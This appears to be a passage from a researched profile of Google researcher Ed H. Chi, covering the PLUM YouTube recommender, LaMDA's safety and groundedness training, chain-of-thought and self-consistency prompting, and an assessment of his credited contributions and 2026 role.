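Older systems store a separate list of numbers for each of millions of videos, and these lists make up most of the model. PLUM instead gives each video a short code, a "Semantic ID", based on its content and on which videos people tend to watch together. Similar videos get similar codes. The team trains the language model on viewing histories and video descriptions until it can write the code of the next video, much as it would the next word of a sentence. Fewer than 5% of the codes it writes don't match a real video.

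He and colleagues compared PLUM with YouTube's best existing candidate generator, which engineers had been improving since work such as the Top-K paper. Users were 42% more likely to click on the long videos PLUM suggested, and 33% more likely to click on the short ones. PLUM also drew on a much wider range of videos. People spent 28% less time on each long video but finished a larger share of it, which suggests that PLUM recommended shorter videos.

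In live tests, the team added either PLUM's suggestions or the same number from the older model to the existing ones. The click rate was 0.76% higher with PLUM for long videos and 4.96% higher for short ones. PLUM went into production on YouTube alongside the older kind of system and has taken over part of its work.

The language model's general knowledge seems to have helped less than the extra training on YouTube data. The researchers measured how often the right video was among the model's top ten predictions. The score was 0.19 for a model with no earlier training, 0.23 for one that started from a language model, 0.27 for one with only the YouTube training, and 0.28 for one with both.

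### Counting the improvements

Chi's biographies put a number on his group's effect on Google's products, and the number keeps growing. All three versions count from 2013.

| Biography | Product improvements | Who delivered them |
|---|---|---|
| Google Research profile, 2021 or later | More than 420 | "His team" |
| Curriculum vitae, 2023 or later | More than 660 | Chi |
| Personal website, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Chi |

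These figures come from Chi and Google, and none of the biographies defines an improvement. It could be a new recommender or a changed setting that adds 0.07% to watching time. The biographies also don't explain how they count work shared with product teams or changes that Google later replaced. The total is believable for a group of 120 people who constantly test small changes, but it measures the group's activity rather than its impact. The first version also gives credit most fairly.

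On his website, Chi adds that this work has brought in "significant $xxB+ revenue" since 2013. The x's stand in for digits, which suggests tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't explain how he calculated the figure, and the claim is too vague to check.

The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, named Chi a Distinguished Scientist in 2014 and included him in its 2022 class of Fellows. According to the publication index entry *Ed H. Chi*, the Fellowship recognized his work on "machine learning and data mining techniques" for social computing and recommender systems, so it covers his work at both PARC and Google.

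## What was his part in Google's language models, and what has he said about AI?

Chi writes on his website that he "oversaw LLM modeling and post-training" for LaMDA, Google's family of language models for conversation. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, usually to make its answers safer or more useful. The claim fits his CV, which lists dialogue systems among the subjects of the group he led from April 2021.

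### LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built and tested the model. Chi is listed second to last among the paper's 60 authors. Several people listed near him were senior, including Quoc Le, Claire Cui and Ray Kurzweil, so his position is consistent with having overseen part of the project, but it doesn't show which part. He was not an author of the 2020 paper on Meena, the earlier Google chatbot whose methods the LaMDA team extended.

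The largest version of LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team first trained it on 1.56 trillion words, which took 1,024 of Google's chips almost 58 days. Post-training took only 64 chips and 36 hours but produced most of the improvement in safety and accuracy.

The researchers wrote safety rules about what LaMDA should never do, such as give medical or financial advice, insult people for their religion or promote conspiracy theories. Crowdworkers and volunteers held 8,000 conversations with the model, sometimes trying to provoke it. Other workers then judged each reply. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three judges saw no violation.

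The team trained LaMDA on these judgments, so that the same model could both write replies and grade them. It writes several candidate replies, discards any that it considers too likely to be unsafe, and ranks the rest:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimated probability that a crowdworker would agree with the label. Suppose a vague reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a more detailed one has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The vague reply scores 3.0 and the detailed one 3.6, so the user sees the detailed one.

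The second problem was that LaMDA made things up. The team took the replies that make claims about the world and measured the share supported by a known source, which they called "groundedness". They gave the model a search system, a calculator and a translator, and trained it to imitate crowdworkers who had looked up its claims and corrected them. If LaMDA's draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, for example, the model sends a query, gets back 35 and rewrites the sentence before the user sees it.

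| Model | Sensible | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no post-training | 76.6% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 2 billion, full post-training | 81.8% | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 137 billion, no post-training | 80.2% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 137 billion, quality and safety training only | 92.8% | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, full post-training | 92.3% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Increasing model size alone did little for safety, and the smallest model with post-training was safer than the largest without it. Training the largest model for quality and safety raised its groundedness by about 10 percentage points, and then training it to look things up with tools added only about 5 more.

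Even so, more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support. In one conversation, two of its replies correctly said that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, but a later one said that he had brought back moon rocks. The safety score also combines all the rules, so a crude joke counts as much as dangerous advice. The team did only limited checks of the crowdworkers' ratings against experts' ratings. Chi and his colleagues had made this kind of comparison for Wikipedia articles in 2008.

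The researchers also tried LaMDA as a music recommender, a task close to Chi's other work. Crowdworkers rated 57% of its messages helpful, compared with 31% for the model without post-training. About 7% of LaMDA's replies contained a broken link.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

LaMDA was much worse at problems with several steps. When a user asked how many of 184,624 apples would be left after giving away 18,371, it answered six.

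In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a simple way to improve such answers. People already put a few solved problems in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, to show it what to do. Wei and colleagues added the steps that led to each solution.

In their illustration, the solved problem is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The new problem is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more.

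| Prompt | Solution shown for Roger | Model's answer for the cafeteria |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 27 |
| Chain-of-thought | 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls; 5 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = **9** |

The model is the same in both cases, with no retraining. It copies the form of the example by writing out the steps, and it predicts each new step from text that includes the earlier ones.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With eight examples in the prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they also included the steps. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained specifically for the task, with a second model to check its answers.

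Wei and colleagues also used LaMDA to test three other explanations for the improvement. The model might have needed only to write down an equation, or only to produce more text before answering. Or the worked examples might have helped it recall relevant knowledge, in which case the steps would work just as well after the answer.

| What LaMDA wrote | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
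| Equation, then answer | 5.4% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% |

Only steps in ordinary language before the answer helped. On easier problems that need one or two steps, an equation was often enough.

The method did not help small models, and made some worse. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, because it wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for improvement at around 100 billion parameters, but that looks too high, since their 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9%.

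Chi and his co-authors read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. They left open whether the network was really "reasoning".

### Taking a vote

A model that writes out its steps can still make a mistake in one of them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) addressed this by having the model solve each problem 40 times and taking the most common final answer. Normally the model picks the most likely next word each time, so it always produces the same solution. They had it choose with some randomness so that the solutions could differ. If five attempts at the cafeteria problem gave 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9, the answer would be 9. This works because there are many ways to go wrong, so wrong solutions are less likely to agree with each other than correct ones.

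On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training and no second model to check the answers. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability. This scored 74.1%, no better than a simple count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

Voting takes more computation because the model has to write 40 solutions instead of one. It also requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. It can't help a model that almost never gets the right answer. The smallest model scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without a vote.

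Since then, developers have begun training models to reason, so users no longer need to supply worked examples. The written steps have also become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Wei and colleagues had hoped these steps would help people understand the model's behaviour and find its mistakes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

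### Did Chi co-invent it?

On his website, Chi writes that he "initiated and oversaw" this research on reasoning, "including co-inventing Chain-of-Thought". His claim to have co-invented Chain-of-Thought is easier to accept than his claim to have initiated and overseen the research.

Chi is the seventh of nine authors on the chain-of-thought paper and the fifth of eight on the self-consistency paper. The first paper gives contact addresses for Jason Wei and Denny Zhou, and the second for Xuezhi Wang and Zhou. The chain-of-thought paper's acknowledgements thank people outside the team but don't specify what each author contributed. If all nine authors count as inventors, Chi does too, but the paper gives no reason to single him out.

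The method had predecessors. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and others with pioneering the use of written steps for mathematics problems in 2017, although that team specially trained a model to do it. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of the field, attributes chain-of-thought prompting to Wei and colleagues, but notes that Maxwell Nye and others had already used intermediate steps, called "scratchpads", in both training and prompts. Nye's group had concentrated on computer programs. Wei and his eight co-authors added the finding that a few examples in ordinary language work across many kinds of problem.

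The claim to have initiated the research is harder to reconcile with Zhou's account. In *LLM Reasoning*, a talk abstract, Zhou describes chain-of-thought and self-consistency as ideas from the reasoning team he "founded and lead" at Google DeepMind. Both men could be right if Zhou's team belonged to a larger group under Chi, or if Chi found the people and computing time for it. But Zhou is the last author of both papers, and his account is more specific. It seems fairest to call Chi a co-author who, by his own account, also had a supervisory role.

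### Bard, Astra and the move to vice president

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, at first using a version of LaMDA. Chi's title on the project was Research Platform Lead, and he writes that he helped to launch it.

Chi was one of many people who worked on Bard. In an August 2023 interview on the podcast *Theory and Practice* (2023), Claire Cui, another of LaMDA's senior authors, said she had worked on LaMDA, the later model PaLM 2 and tuning with "a lot of folks, of course, not just me".

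In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, to form Google DeepMind. Chi moved to the new organisation and remained a Distinguished Scientist. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in 2024.

Chi also writes that his team "demonstrated Astra universal assistant agents". Astra is Google's prototype of an assistant that can see through a phone's camera and talk about what it sees. The evidence for his role is his own account, in which he doesn't specify which parts his team built.

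He probably became VP of Research in 2024 or 2025. A CV that Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, posted for a 2024 camp lists him as a Distinguished Scientist, while his website, which has a copyright date of 2025, lists the new title. Neither gives the date of the promotion, and the CV may already have been out of date when the academy posted it.

The newer biography also adds the honour "AASF Fellow". The initials probably stand for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that represents Asian American researchers. Chi doesn't say what year he became a fellow or why.

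### The 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Google announced new leadership for its AI laboratory. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini.

Several of Chi's co-authors left that summer. Quoc Le, who had worked with him on LaMDA and both reasoning papers, co-founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. GeekWire names the other three founders as Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals. Noam Shazeer, another LaMDA author, went to OpenAI.

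Chi was not one of the four founders, and Nolan does not list him among the departures. In November, *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社 on the laboratory under Kavukcuoglu, named Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals as examples of researchers who had left. Five days after the reorganisation, Chi's website still listed him as VP of Research at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence, since few people update their websites within a week, but he probably kept his post.

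### What he has said about AI

On 11 September 2025 Chi gave a lecture in English at Academia Sinica under his Chinese name, 紀懷新. In the abstract of *The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant* (2025), he argued that AI had moved "way beyond the old days" of building separate tools for tasks such as recommendation and decision support. He expected them to give way to a single model that can reason and understand images, video and audio. He also named research on personalization and "user alignment" as a trend. "User alignment" here seems to mean fitting an assistant to the person using it.

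This is a striking position for someone who had spent much of his time at Google on recommender systems, though PLUM, the YouTube recommender from the same year, was a step in that direction.

In Taipei in July 2026, Chi said he expected AI's next milestone to be a move from "System 1" to "System 2", according to DIGITIMES's *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*. Psychologists use these terms for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. This change was already well under way. Chain-of-thought prompting was an early step, and in September 2024 OpenAI had released a model trained to reason at length.

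The LaMDA paper is more informative about responsible AI than either talk, though Chi is only one of its 60 authors. The paper warns that users might not realise they are talking to a machine, or might attribute a personality to it. It also warns that someone could use such a system to imitate a particular person's way of talking and spread misinformation. It acknowledges that its safety score would miss slower harms, such as a user becoming dependent on the system, and that rules written for the United States might not suit other societies.

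In Taipei in 2025 and 2026, Chi spoke about what AI could do and how people would use it. His remarks there don't show what he thinks about catastrophic risk or regulation, and it would be a mistake to assume he shares Google's positions.
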